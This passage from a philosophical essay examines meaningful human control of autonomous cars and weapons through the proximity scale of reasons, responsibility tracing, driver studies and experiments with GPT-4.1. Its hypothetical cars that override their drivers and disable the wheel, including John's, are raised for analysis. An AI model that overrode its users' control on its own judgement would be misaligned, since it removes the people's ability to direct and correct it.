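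Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the relevant reasons attach to roles. They discuss AI agents that work for long periods under limits a person sets beforehand, such as one that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Everyone may have some reason to respect confidentiality, but she has to follow her institution's confidentiality rule because she is a member, and make time for her students because she supervises them. The agent tracks reasons that she has because of her roles, so the reasons are hers. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits their framework to cases in which someone has such a role.

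In one respect, a commander is an ideal case for the reply, because few roles come with such explicit duties. Unlike a passer-by with the same information, a commander who approves strikes has to consider who else is on the road. If the munition's behaviour depends on those considerations, it makes sense to call them the commander's reasons.

But the roles of the operator, the developer and the ministry also give them reasons to spare the bus, so whether a munition spares or hits it doesn't show whether the munition follows the commander's reasons in particular. Its behaviour can show this only where the four parties' reasons differ, for instance if only the commander wants the trucks near a certain bridge left alone.

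A worse difficulty arises when something goes wrong. Veluwenkamp quotes Calvert and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. Applied to weapons, this would make a commander less responsible the worse the munition tracked human reasons, which would reward using bad munitions. The commander's responsibility for the bus surely depends on what the role required and what the commander did about it, even if the munition tracked nothing at all. The reply from roles shows that reasons can belong to someone, but not that tracking assigns responsibility, because the role assigns it. Veluwenkamp's preferred course therefore still looks best.

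### When reasons do not settle what to do

Even when people agree on whose reasons count, those reasons may not determine one best action. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the matter, and it usually wouldn't. Raz believes that in most of our choices, reason permits several options and requires none of them.

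Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages. Officers have met mutinies with everything from negotiation to executions, and the officer in charge has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could give each consideration a numerical weight and compute the best response, but Kozlovski thinks the result would be absurd. Several responses are defensible, and no calculation can show that one of them is best, even with more information or computing power.

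A condition that requires a system to do what the balance of reasons supports is hard to apply when the reasons do not settle the choice. Restricting the system to normative reasons does not help, because those are often the ones that fail to settle it. Siebert and colleagues propose setting explicit moral boundaries for a system, which shortens the list of reasons it must consider but can still leave two options where neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Kozlovski argues that ranking reasons by their distance from the action also fails if it requires a common unit that may not exist.

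The bus is an easy case, because the munition clearly should not hit it. A harder case would arise if, at 11:40, the munition had found a real enemy truck passing a row of farmhouses. It could strike at once, at some risk to the people in the houses, or wait for open road and perhaps lose the truck. Reasonable commanders might disagree about which to choose. Tracking rules out some behaviour, such as diving at a farmhouse, but it permits both striking and waiting.

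The gap then reappears in answerability. Kozlovski imagines an AI system that recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another when the reasons do not decide between them. If the system cites only the first patient's age, the doctor cannot justify the choice, because other factors favoured the second patient. Similarly, someone who lost a relative in a farmhouse could ask why the munition did not wait, and replying that striking was one of the acceptable options would explain little.

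Kozlovski mentions several remedies without endorsing one. Designers could replace a vague standard with a precise one, chosen more or less arbitrarily. They could make systems abstain when the reasons don't settle the choice, although this would make a system useless if such cases are common. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang recommends, people could commit to one option, which she thinks gives them a new reason to choose it. For the munition, the commander could make that commitment the evening before by ordering it to wait whenever houses are close. The commander would then have made the choice and could defend it, but would have made it without seeing the road.

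### Attempts to measure tracking

Tracking is about what a system would do if circumstances were different, so experimenters can test it by changing the circumstances. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE-Drive* with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. They asked three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions "mini" and "nano", to decide what a self-driving car stuck behind a cyclist should do. The opposite lane was empty, but solid lines made overtaking illegal. In an earlier study, most experts had recommended overtaking anyway.

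The researchers ran each version of the prompt 30 times. Some versions contained only the task, while others added 13 kinds of human reason, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, with instructions to put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh the rest. The table gives the number of runs, out of 30, in which the model decided to overtake.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
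| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Task, reasons and step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Task, reasons and a comparison of both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the stated reasons, no model ever overtook, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or a comparison. So the reasons changed the behaviour of at least the two larger models.

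Suryana and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 using the comparison prompt with an oncoming car added, in 120 combinations of circumstances, again with 30 runs each. In their statistical model, the probability of overtaking was 12.4% in the baseline condition, where the oncoming car was closest. It rose to 74.3% with the longest time to collision, and to 34.9% with another car waiting behind. A passenger in a hurry lowered it to 5.6%, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and the time spent behind the cyclist had no significant effect.

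The largest coefficient was for asking the model to explain itself in only a few sentences, which is not a reason for or against overtaking. With that request in the prompt, the probability of overtaking fell to 0.2%. In an earlier round with no limit on the explanation, the model overtook more often with a car coming the other way (93% of runs) than on an empty road (77%). Some of what moved these decisions looks a lot like the background snow that led an image classifier to label an animal a wolf.

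The design also limits what the positive result means. The models received all 13 reasons or none, so the experiment did not test whether changing one particular reason would change a decision. The abstract describes assessing whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but the discussion disclaims any causal conclusion. Since the experimenters added the text, it is fair to say that the text changed the decisions, but it may have done so either by supplying reasons or by suggesting that breaking the rule was allowed. Newer models, which the researchers left out because of cost and access, might behave differently.

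A study of real drivers approached tracking from the other side. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, used interviews with 103 people who drove with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a system that steers and brakes but needs constant supervision. They kept 99 interviews, searched them for words such as "brake" close to words such as "safe" or "trust", and judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. These are the totals across accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane:

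| What the driver expressed | Car followed the driver's reasons | Car did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never reported feeling unsafe when the car did what they expected. This is weak evidence of a link between the two, because the driver's feeling and the evidence about the car usually came from the same remark. The 13 cases in which the two did not match are more informative. One driver felt safe because they kept a foot on the pedal, ready to override sudden braking. Another admired the car for moving into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. Feeling safe is therefore poor evidence that a system is tracking one's reasons. The study also covered only drivers' reasons, although cyclists and pedestrians have an interest in how the car behaves.

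In the Delft doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) returns to these interviews and concludes that Tesla's systems do not fully meet the conditions for meaningful human control. Drivers generally accepted that they were responsible for supervising the car, but several had hung weights on the steering wheel to make it seem that their hands were on it.

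The thesis also reports a simulator experiment in which 24 drivers faced automation that failed without warning. In one mode, either the driver or the automation steered. In the other, both acted on the wheel at once, and the driver could feel the automation's force. Drivers reported more control, understanding and safety with the shared wheel. But most of the behavioural measures that the researchers expected to correlate with a sense of control showed no significant relationship to it. With only 24 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed real relationships. Suryana concludes that driving data can capture aspects of tracking in particular interactions, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone.

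The convoy case shows why. By testing the munition's classifier on thousands of images of buses and trucks with varied covers, colours and light, engineers could discover that it depends on canvas. They could also estimate how often it mistakes a bus for a truck, at least in conditions like those they tried. They would not learn whether the commander saw the results or who decided that the error rate was acceptable. Suppose two armies have identical munitions, but one army's commander reads about the errors with buses and launches anyway, while the other army's ministry hides the report. Every test of the munitions would give the same results, but different people would be to blame.

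Testing still affects responsibility, because it changes what people can claim not to have known. A commander who has read that the classifier confuses buses with trucks cannot claim that a mistaken strike on a bus was unforeseeable. If nobody ran the test, the victims' families can ask who should have run it.

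## The proximity scale of human reasons

Engineers can test whether a munition responds to human reasons, but the people in the chain may have reasons that conflict. The ministry wants civilians spared, the commander wants the convoy stopped, and an operator who has second thoughts may want to recall the munition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour, on what they call the proximity scale. They worried that designers guided only by the vague word "relevant" would choose among reasons arbitrarily, and wanted to offer a more objective guide.

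### From braking to the law

The scale grew out of John Michon's 1985 model of driving, which divides a driver's work into three levels: strategic planning (such as deciding where to go), tactical manoeuvring (such as overtaking) and operational control (such as steering and braking). Each level constrains the one below. For example, a driver who has decided to go home has a reason to take the next exit, which in turn gives them a reason to steer right.

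Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think a definition of control taken directly from this model would be too easy to satisfy. People would control a car as long as it responded to their plans, manoeuvres or operations, so a passenger who merely named a destination would be in control of a car whose workings they did not understand. The definition would also put software in control whenever it steers, although only humans can be responsible for what happens. The commander in the convoy case would easily count as being in control, since the munition flew to the right area and looked for trucks.

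The proximity scale combines Michon's levels of driving tasks with the philosophy of intention. Operational tasks correspond to proximal intentions and strategic tasks to distal ones, with tactical tasks somewhere between. The borders are drawn for convenience, because both models divide a continuous range. The scale also extends beyond the driver's own intentions to norms and values, which brings in other people and institutions. It even includes traffic lights, because they reflect the intentions of whoever regulates the road.

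The last column of this table applies the scale to the convoy case.

| Kind of reason | Example from driving | Typical holder | In the convoy case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational (proximal intention) | Brake now | Driver | "Dive at that vehicle", which no human ever intended |
| Tactical | Overtake this cyclist | Driver | Start searching the area at 06:00 (operator) |
| Strategic (distal intention or plan) | Get home safely tonight | Driver | Stop the convoy by striking trucks in this area (commander) |
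| Norm | Stop and help after an accident | Government | The rules for using autonomous weapons (ministry) |
| Value | Protect people on the road | Society | Spare civilians (society) |

One person can have reasons at several levels. The commander has a plan but presumably also cares about civilians, and a system might respond to only one of these.

### A delay on Mars

A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. Proximal reasons are usually closer in time to the behaviour and explain it in more detail. The plan to drive home consists of many turns, lane changes and speed adjustments, while the intention to brake contains no simpler intentions. A plan affects the car's behaviour only through these smaller steps.

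The scale has no units, so a reason can only be more or less proximal than another reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with a vehicle on Mars. Someone on Earth steers it away from a crater, and the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. The delay applies equally to every other reason, such as the plan for the day's drive, so the intention to steer is still the most proximal. They conclude that a delay between human reasons and a system's behaviour does not affect the scale.

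This is correct as a claim about order. The ministry, commander and operator would be in the same order if the munition had struck at 06:05 instead of 11:40. But the order leaves out the length of the delay, which matters most in the convoy case. Whether the vehicle on Mars misses the crater depends on how far it travels in 14 minutes, but the crater doesn't move. On the convoy's road, a morning's traffic can come and go between 06:05 and 11:40.

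A reason becomes outdated only when the facts behind it change, and some facts change much faster than others. The ministry's rule against attacking civilians may still be valid after decades, while an operator's belief that the road is empty may be useless after ten minutes. The most proximal reasons are therefore often the first to become outdated. To allow for this, a designer would need to know each reason's actual age and how long the facts behind it are likely to hold, but the scale includes neither.

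### When time and complexity disagree

Suppose the ministry ordered in the spring, "Never strike a white vehicle." Months later, at 11:39, an operator watching a video feed weighs the value of a truck against the risk to nearby houses, considers that school has just ended, and decides that the munition should wait. The ministry's order is the more distal reason if we measure by time, but the operator's judgement is more distal if we measure by complexity, because the order is much simpler.

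Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the scale a "two-dimensional space", which makes some reasons hard to rank. One reason is clearly more distal than another only if it is at least as far away in both complexity and age, and further in one of them. In every other case, someone has to decide how much extra complexity counts as much as a month of extra age. Kozlovski's doubt about whether reasons share a common unit applies here too.

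A defender of the scale could reply that one reason is more complex than another if it includes the other as a part. Braking is part of getting home, so we can rank the two without a unit of measurement. This works well within one person's plan, but it can't rank the operator's judgement about the houses against the order about white vehicles, because neither is part of the other.

The developer is even harder to place. The developer trained the classifier two years before the strike, but the classifier selects which vehicle the munition dives at, the most detailed decision of all. The developer's choices are therefore closer to the strike in detail than anything the commander decided, though further from it in time.

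Later descriptions of the scale make this problem worse by adding a third dimension, space. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe distal reasons as further away in space as well as time. A pilot steering a drone from another continent would then have reasons that are distal in space but proximal in time and complexity. The scale is clearest when all three dimensions agree, as they mostly do for a person driving a car.

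### The 2016 Tesla crash

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a 2016 crash involving a Tesla Model S on "Autopilot", another of the company's systems that the driver has to supervise constantly. The car's sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the car drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla argued that the car had behaved as its limited abilities allowed, and that the driver had not been monitoring it despite several warnings.

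The car was under control if judged only by the driver's proximal intentions. It would have slowed if he had pressed the brake in time, and it would have returned control to him if he had taken the wheel. He did neither, and the car kept driving itself, as he seemed to want.

But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car failed in two ways to respond to this more distal reason. It did not detect the lorry, and some time before that, it did not detect that the driver was unable to intervene. A car that had detected this could have slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane.

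That earlier failure is the more useful finding, since no theory of reasons is needed to see that a car should not hit a lorry. The scale draws attention to the period before the lorry appeared, when the car was following one of the driver's reasons at the expense of another. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap because the driver had stopped pursuing his general aim himself, and the car could not always pursue it for him.

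They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control. A car that could carry out a plan as reliably as today's cars respond to the brake pedal might give its driver more of that control. Baum and colleagues, discussing AI agents, point out that a system can follow proximal reasons perfectly while failing to follow distal ones.

The munition's failure was almost the reverse of the Tesla's. The Tesla followed its driver's proximal intentions, while the munition had only the commander's plan to follow and departed from that plan when it dived at a bus.

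### Two rules for conflicting reasons

A car that responds to many reasons needs a way to choose between them when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple algorithm:

1. Follow a proximal reason only if no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. Of the reasons that pass this test, follow the most proximal.

In the 2016 crash, these rules would not have let the driver leave the car unsupervised once doing so endangered his safe arrival. They generally favour safety and society's rules over the individual driver's freedom. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present them as one of several possible policies, and accept that another might put some of the user's proximal reasons first.

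Two invented drivers illustrate the rules. Lucy is driving home in thick fog. Her car has an autopilot, but she distrusts it and steers herself. She cannot see a wrecked car in her lane. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck. It overrides her intention to drive straight on because that intention conflicts with her plan to get home safely. The rest of the time, the car lets her drive.

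John reaches the same place with his autopilot on. His car drives around the wreck and starts to pull over. He knows he ought to help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and tries to accelerate, but the wheel and pedals stop working. The car parks with its hazard lights on and calls the emergency services, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. A legal duty to rescue is more distal than John's plan to go home, so it overrides both his plan and his attempt to accelerate.

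Lucy's story is easier to accept because the car serves her own purpose. The story also shows that the rules need more than a list of reasons, since driving straight on and getting home safely conflict only because of the wreck. The car needs more information about the road than the person it overrules has. If it misidentified a patch of steam as a wreck, the same rules would make it swerve against the wishes of a driver who could see that the lane was clear.

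John's story raises the question of which distal reasons should take priority. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, note that a society may want to give more freedom to someone rushing to an emergency room than to someone rushing to work. If John had an injured child in the back seat, his car would still follow the two rules and park, unless someone had written an exception into the law or ranked a more distal value above the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not necessarily advocating cars like John's, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should follow.

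The same difficulty arises when a driver swerves over a solid line to avoid a collision, an example mentioned in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023). Crossing the line is prohibited but may be justified, and the driver can defend the decision before a judge. Under the two rules, the traffic law is more distal than the intention to swerve, so the car stays in its lane and crashes. A designer could avoid this by making the protection of life more distal than the law, but the car would then have to judge when that value overrides the law. Mecacci and colleagues doubt that vehicles will have the moral sensitivity to do this in the foreseeable future.

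Experts on automated driving do not seem to rank reasons by distance either. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 of them for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) and sorted their answers into 13 categories of reason across normative, strategic, tactical and operational levels. The interviews included a case much like the one later given to the vision-language models, in which a car is stuck behind a cyclist where solid lines forbid overtaking. The experts consistently put safety first but treated obedience to traffic law as flexible. The two rules would keep the car behind the cyclist for as long as the lines lasted. Interviews with 18 people, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, cannot settle what a car should do, but the answers suggest that a reason does not get its weight from being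 distal.

Other researchers avoid a strict order. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) expresses each party's reasons as a mathematical function, gives the parties adjustable weights, and adds a term that penalizes leaving any party out. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), the car plans again only when its fit with human reasons falls below a threshold. In both approaches, avoiding a large loss for a cyclist can outweigh a small gain in legal compliance, which the two rules do not allow. However, somebody has to choose the weights or the threshold.

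### An operator who wants to abort

Suppose the operator can still reach the munition at 11:39 and wants to abort a strike that the commander planned. The law is the most distal reason, the commander's plan comes next, and the operator's wish is the most proximal.

If the law forbids the strike, the rules give the right result. The plan conflicts with the law, so the munition must not follow the plan and does not strike. But it is unclear whether the operator's wish still counts as a reason. Read literally, the first rule excludes the wish because it conflicts with the more distal plan, even though the law has already overridden that plan. On this reading, the law is the only reason the munition does not strike.

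This matters if the operator also wants to choose how to abort, for example by sending the munition into an empty field. The law forbids the strike but may not specify where the munition should land instead. On the literal reading, nothing then determines where it lands. It would be more sensible to ignore a distal reason once a still more distal one has defeated it, so that the operator's choice of field stands. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not say which reading they intend.

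If the law permits the strike but does not require it, the result is much worse. The law then conflicts with neither the plan nor the operator's wish to abort, but the wish still conflicts with the plan, and the munition strikes. The operator, who can see the road, may have a very good reason to abort, such as houses that nobody knew about the evening before. The plan made overnight still overrides that reason because the plan is older and more general.

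The ministry could fix this with a standing rule that any operator may abort any strike. The rule would be more distal than the commander's plan and would override it. It would also treat stopping and striking differently, which the proximity scale does not do by itself. There is a good argument for this difference, since a mistaken abort usually lets a truck escape, while a mistaken strike may kill a busload of people. However, an aborted strike can also lead to deaths if the truck is carrying ammunition to the front.

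The bus is the worst case. Suppose the operator sees on the video feed that the vehicle is a bus and tries to abort. Aborting does not actually conflict with the commander's plan, which was to hit military trucks, and the law forbids the strike anyway. But if the munition's software applies the rules, it relies on its own label, which identifies the vehicle as a military truck. Under that label, the law permits the strike and aborting conflicts with the plan. The munition would reject the abort because of the mistake the operator was trying to correct.

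Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have a partial answer. They consider the objection that machines may not be intelligent enough to recognise reasons and conflicts, and reply that the "system" includes people, who can do some of the recognising. On this view the rules could govern the whole arrangement of ministry, commander, operator and munition, and a human could decide whether the abort conflicts with the plan. That would protect the passengers in this version of the case, but only because a person is watching the road and can reach the munition, whereas nobody was watching the road in the original case.

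### Putting numbers on control

Calvert and Mecacci turned the scale into equations and tried them in a computer simulation of an automated car that repeatedly meets a cyclist and has to decide when to overtake. They define three quantities:

- control = tracking + tracing
- tracking = safety + travel time
- tracing = knowledge × capability

The four components run roughly from 0 to 1. Safety stands for a tactical reason, people's general intention not to cause an accident or make others feel unsafe. Travel time stands for a strategic reason, the driver's wish to complete the route quickly. With the settings they chose, the formulas for the components are as follows:

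- Safety = [log(gap to the cyclist ÷ speed) + log(gap to the centre line ÷ speed)] ÷ 5, cut off below 0 and above 1.
- Travel time = 0.8 × (a term that shrinks the longer passing takes) + 0.2 × (1 − difference from the desired speed ÷ desired speed).
- Knowledge = 0.4 + 0.6 × (a term that grows towards 1 with the number of encounters).
- Capability = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × share of encounters that went badly), which simplifies to 1 minus that share.

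The car overtakes as soon as 2 × knowledge × capability × safety exceeds the travel-time score. That score drops while the car waits behind the cyclist, so the safety score needed to overtake also drops, which resembles growing impatience. Once the car starts to overtake, it continues without reassessing the decision, much like a munition that nobody can recall.

The simulated cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and weaves, partly at random. The car prefers 12 metres per second and has up to a minute to pass. If the cyclist swerves into its path, Calvert and Mecacci record a "bad experience", meaning that the two would collide unless the car took evasive action. After each one, the car leaves a gap one centimetre larger in future. Over 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer and the control score rose.

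Some of that rise was certain in advance, because knowledge grows with every encounter regardless of what happens. The score would tend to go up even if the car's driving stayed the same. The safety formula as printed is also puzzling. The simulated lane has only 1.2 metres to spare, so at 12 metres per second both logarithms are negative for any gap that fits. Safety would always be zero and the car would never overtake, so the simulation presumably used some other scaling.

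Adding the tracking and tracing scores is even more questionable, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both conditions, and a sum lets a high score on one make up for a zero on the other. A car could score well even if nobody responsible for it understood it. Calvert and Mecacci call the choice to add arbitrary and say there is no evidence for or against it. Yet they multiply knowledge by capability because they consider each worthless without the other, and the same argument seems to apply to tracking and tracing.

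In these equations, the scale supplies only the labels "tactical" and "strategic", and the two reasons count equally. Under the two-rule algorithm, travel time would have taken priority over safety whenever they conflicted, because travel time is the strategic reason and therefore more distal. In the stories about Lucy and John, the rules favoured safety only because safety appeared there as a plan or a law. Calvert and Mecacci left norms, values and law out of the equations because of their "immense complexity", so the distal half of the scale is missing.

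They present the case as a demonstration, not as validation of the model. They call the parameter values arbitrary but logical, warn against reading much into the absolute numbers, and did not compare the model with other methods because they thought no such comparison would be valid. They also hold that control comes only in degrees, with no theoretical maximum, so a score makes most sense in a comparison, for example between the same car at two different times. The model does show that such equations can be written, and it makes explicit the choices that a phrase like "tracks human reasons" leaves unstated.

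### A framework for any system

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) uses no equations and takes a much wider scope. He reviews work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, derives nine principles from it, and maps who and what can influence an autonomous system. The system, its user and any remote supervisor are closest. Designers, user training and the physical surroundings come next, and government, regulators and society are furthest away.

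The wider view is an improvement for weapons. Calvert criticises a 2022 framework for autonomous weapons because it concentrates on the operator and leaves out the many other people who influence what a weapon does. He also cites Merel Ekelhof's point that military control is distributed, so a person can exercise some of it without a direct link to the weapon. In the convoy case, the map would include the developer and the ministry from the start. The commander has no obvious place on it because the role falls between user and government, although an army could add a place for it.

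However, the map mostly arranges people and institutions, whereas the original scale arranged reasons. Lucy's car helped her because it could distinguish between two of her own reasons, and a map that shows only "the user" cannot represent that distinction.

Calvert also adds two kinds of updating that bear on stale reasons. In "distal updating", people such as designers and regulators deliberately change a system, or its user's role, after evaluating how the system performs. For example, a developer who learns that the classifier confuses buses with trucks could send out a corrected version, and the ministry could ban flights over bus routes until it arrives. In "proximal updating", the user or the system itself improves through experience.

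Both kinds of updating have limits here. A correction on the ground does not help with a munition that left at 06:00 and nobody can reach. Calvert also does not say how often people should update a system, which a commander would need to know before relying on a two-year-old classifier. And he is too optimistic about machines that learn. He writes that an automated vehicle that uses AI can be assumed to be getting better at following human reasons, but a system can also learn the wrong thing from examples, as the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow did.

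Calvert presents no new data for the framework. He consulted six experts about which related concepts to include and sketches how a hospital might apply the framework to AI diagnosis, but he leaves validation to people in each field. He admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they applied their methods mostly in desk research and simulations.

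Most existing experiments concern the proximal end of the scale. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, say that methods for evaluating meaningful human control are still underdeveloped. In a simulator experiment also reported in Suryana's thesis, they found that drivers felt less understood by the car the more their force on the steering wheel conflicted with the automation's. They treat this as preliminary evidence, partly because all the drivers were aged between 23 and 36 and came from the student and research community in Delft. A sensor on a steering wheel can detect a conflict between two proximal intentions, but it is much harder to say what instrument would detect a conflict with a plan, let alone with a law.

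### Distance and blame

In the convoy case, a commander who has read the report on the classifier's errors with buses is more culpable than one whose ministry hid it, although their plans have the same place on the scale. The case therefore does not support reading the scale as a measure of blame, with responsibility decreasing from the operator to the commander to the ministry.

Distance can also change while blame stays the same. A commander who approves the strike at 05:55 instead of the evening before is closer to it in time, but no more to blame if they know just as much about the classifier and the road. The scale does not measure what people know or can do.

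The most proximal person is not always the best candidate for responsibility either. In the Tesla crash, the driver was closest to the brake, but Mecacci and colleagues argue that people bear less responsibility and blame when they have had no fair opportunity to meet their obligations. Their example is a driver who has to supervise a car for longer than a person can pay attention. Some of the blame might then belong to whoever designed or advertised such a car, although they are further away on the scale.

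Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the amount and nature of a person's responsibility are beyond the scope of their theory and depend on further philosophical, cultural and social questions.

The scale is more useful for answerability, because an inquiry can use it to decide what to ask each person. The operator can explain why they launched at 06:00, the commander why they chose that area and that type of target, and the ministry why it allowed such weapons over a road with a bus service. The top row of the table, where a human intention about this particular vehicle would normally be, is empty. The ministry, the developer and the commander each helped to leave it empty, and an inquiry could reasonably ask all of them what they understood about the classifier used in place of that intention.

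## Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision

If nobody could reach the munition after 06:00, nobody in the convoy case could have prevented the strike at 11:40, but that does not excuse everyone. A driver who is too drunk to brake for a pedestrian cannot prevent the crash, yet hardly anyone would excuse the driver. Philosophers explain this by tracing the driver's responsibility back to an earlier choice. The tracing condition for autonomous systems adapts this explanation, which concerned one person at two times, to machines and the many people involved with them.

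### The drunk driver

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home because his reflexes are so slow. He could not help it at that moment, but he could have helped getting drunk. The argument that he is responsible goes roughly as follows:

1. Dan did not have enough control to avoid the pedestrian.
2. Earlier, he had control over whether he got drunk.
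3. His getting drunk led to the accident.
4. While he was still in control, we could reasonably have expected him to know that getting drunk might lead to such an accident.
5. So Dan is responsible for the accident.

If Dan had been in control at the crash, he would be responsible for his driving in the ordinary way, without any need to trace responsibility to an earlier choice. But control over an earlier choice is not enough by itself to make someone responsible for its outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a variation in which someone secretly drugs the driver's tea. The driver chose to drink the tea but had no reason to expect its effect, so responsibility traces back to whoever drugged it.

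Foreseeability is easy to establish in drunk driving cases because everyone knows, or should know, that drinking impairs driving. It is much less clear what a developer should know about a classifier two years before it mislabels a bus.

### Jeff the jerk

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that look suitable for tracing fail because the person could not reasonably have foreseen the later outcome. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who has to tell long-serving employees that they are losing their jobs, and is rude and inconsiderate about it. At 15, Jeff concluded that the boys who got attention from girls were jerks, and set out to become one. His parents thought it was a phase, the girls responded well, and within a school year the act had become his character. He did not foresee that he would one day fire people callously, and nobody could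 have expected a 15-year-old to.

Vargas expects us to judge that Jeff is responsible for how he fired his employees, even though by then he could not behave differently. Tracing is supposed to explain why he is responsible, but when Jeff could still choose his character, he could not have foreseen the firings. Vargas sees three possible responses: give up tracing, rethink how much knowledge responsibility requires, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

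Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control at all. People can act out of habit and still respond to reasons, and we blame jerks partly because we assume they could rise above it. Even if Jeff really can't, they think Vargas describes the outcome too narrowly. It could be any of these:

- Jeff fires these employees on this day in this way.
- Jeff callously fires some employees, somewhere, because of his character.
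- Jeff treats some people badly because of his character.

A 15-year-old could hardly foresee that he would fire anybody, but he could foresee that a jerk will treat people badly. Fischer and Tognazzini think that is enough for him to be responsible. People are also held responsible for what they do when drunk, even though they didn't know in advance exactly what they would do.

Vargas anticipated this reply and suggested changing the story so that Jeff believes he is becoming "cool". Fischer and Tognazzini answer that it makes no difference what Jeff called it, because he should still have expected to end up treating people badly. This is less convincing than their reply to the original story, because the dispute is about whether a boy who got almost nothing but encouragement should have expected that. Other philosophers, including Timpe (2011) in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on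 Moral Responsibility*, have tried to defend tracing by looking more closely at what a person has to know to be responsible.

### The developer, two years earlier

Whether the developer could have foreseen the strike on the bus also depends on how broadly we describe it. Two years earlier, the developer could certainly have foreseen that a classifier error might harm someone, but not that a munition would hit this bus on this road at 11:40.

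The broad description makes responsibility too easy to establish. Anyone who writes weapons software or makes kitchen knives can foresee that an error might hurt someone, however careful they are. Fischer and Tognazzini do not give a general rule for how broad a description may be. Their description works for Jeff because treating people badly is what was wrong with becoming a jerk. For the developer, the description should likewise mention whatever was wrong with the training.

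Suppose the developer trained the classifier on thousands of pictures of trucks and hardly any of buses. The relevant outcome is then that the classifier mistakes a bus for a truck, which a competent developer could have foreseen. If the developer instead tested the classifier thoroughly on buses and reported the remaining error rate to the ministry, there may be no fault in the developer's work to trace the deaths back to.

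The error need not have been likely. In another of Vargas's cases, Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers, tosses his four-year-old niece in the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. Fischer and Tognazzini hold him responsible because he could have foreseen that he might drop her, even if he could not have foreseen that he would.

A developer who thinks only about the score on test images resembles the Jeff who thinks he is becoming cool. Both pursue something that looks like success, get approval for it, and overlook the harm it may do. But the developer has much less of an excuse, because the developer is an adult whose job includes finding out how the software fails, so the reply that seemed too hard on a 15-year-old is reasonable here.

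The developer might still be excused because of how the army used the munition. If the ministry ordered a classifier for a closed desert range with no civilian traffic, the developer had no reason to expect bus routes. Responsibility would then trace back to whoever decided to use the munition elsewhere.

In one sense, the developer is also entirely unlike Dan and Jeff. Shabo describes a tracing principle as specifying when an earlier act exposes us to blame for what we do later, while our judgement is seriously impaired. The developer had full control when training the classifier and did nothing later, and what followed was a consequence of that training.

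This makes the developer a good case for philosophers who think tracing is unnecessary. According to *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016), Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains responsibility in tracing cases. On this view, Dan was reckless when he drank before driving, and we need no special principle to transfer blame to the moment of the crash. Flummer defends tracing against King and Khoury, who holds that blame never depends on results. King's account seems sufficient for the developer, whoever is right about Dan. We can ask whether the training was negligent and whether the strike was the kind of harm whose risk made it negligent.

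### At least one person who understands

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing in two ways, because autonomous systems involve several people as well as machines that make their own selections. They use the philosopher Frances Kamm's example of tracing responsibility from one person to another. A captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to have them all shot if he refuses. If Jim chooses, Kamm traces responsibility for the threat back to the captain, who created the dilemma.

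For a system to be under meaningful human control, they require at least one person involved in designing or using it who meets both of these conditions:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

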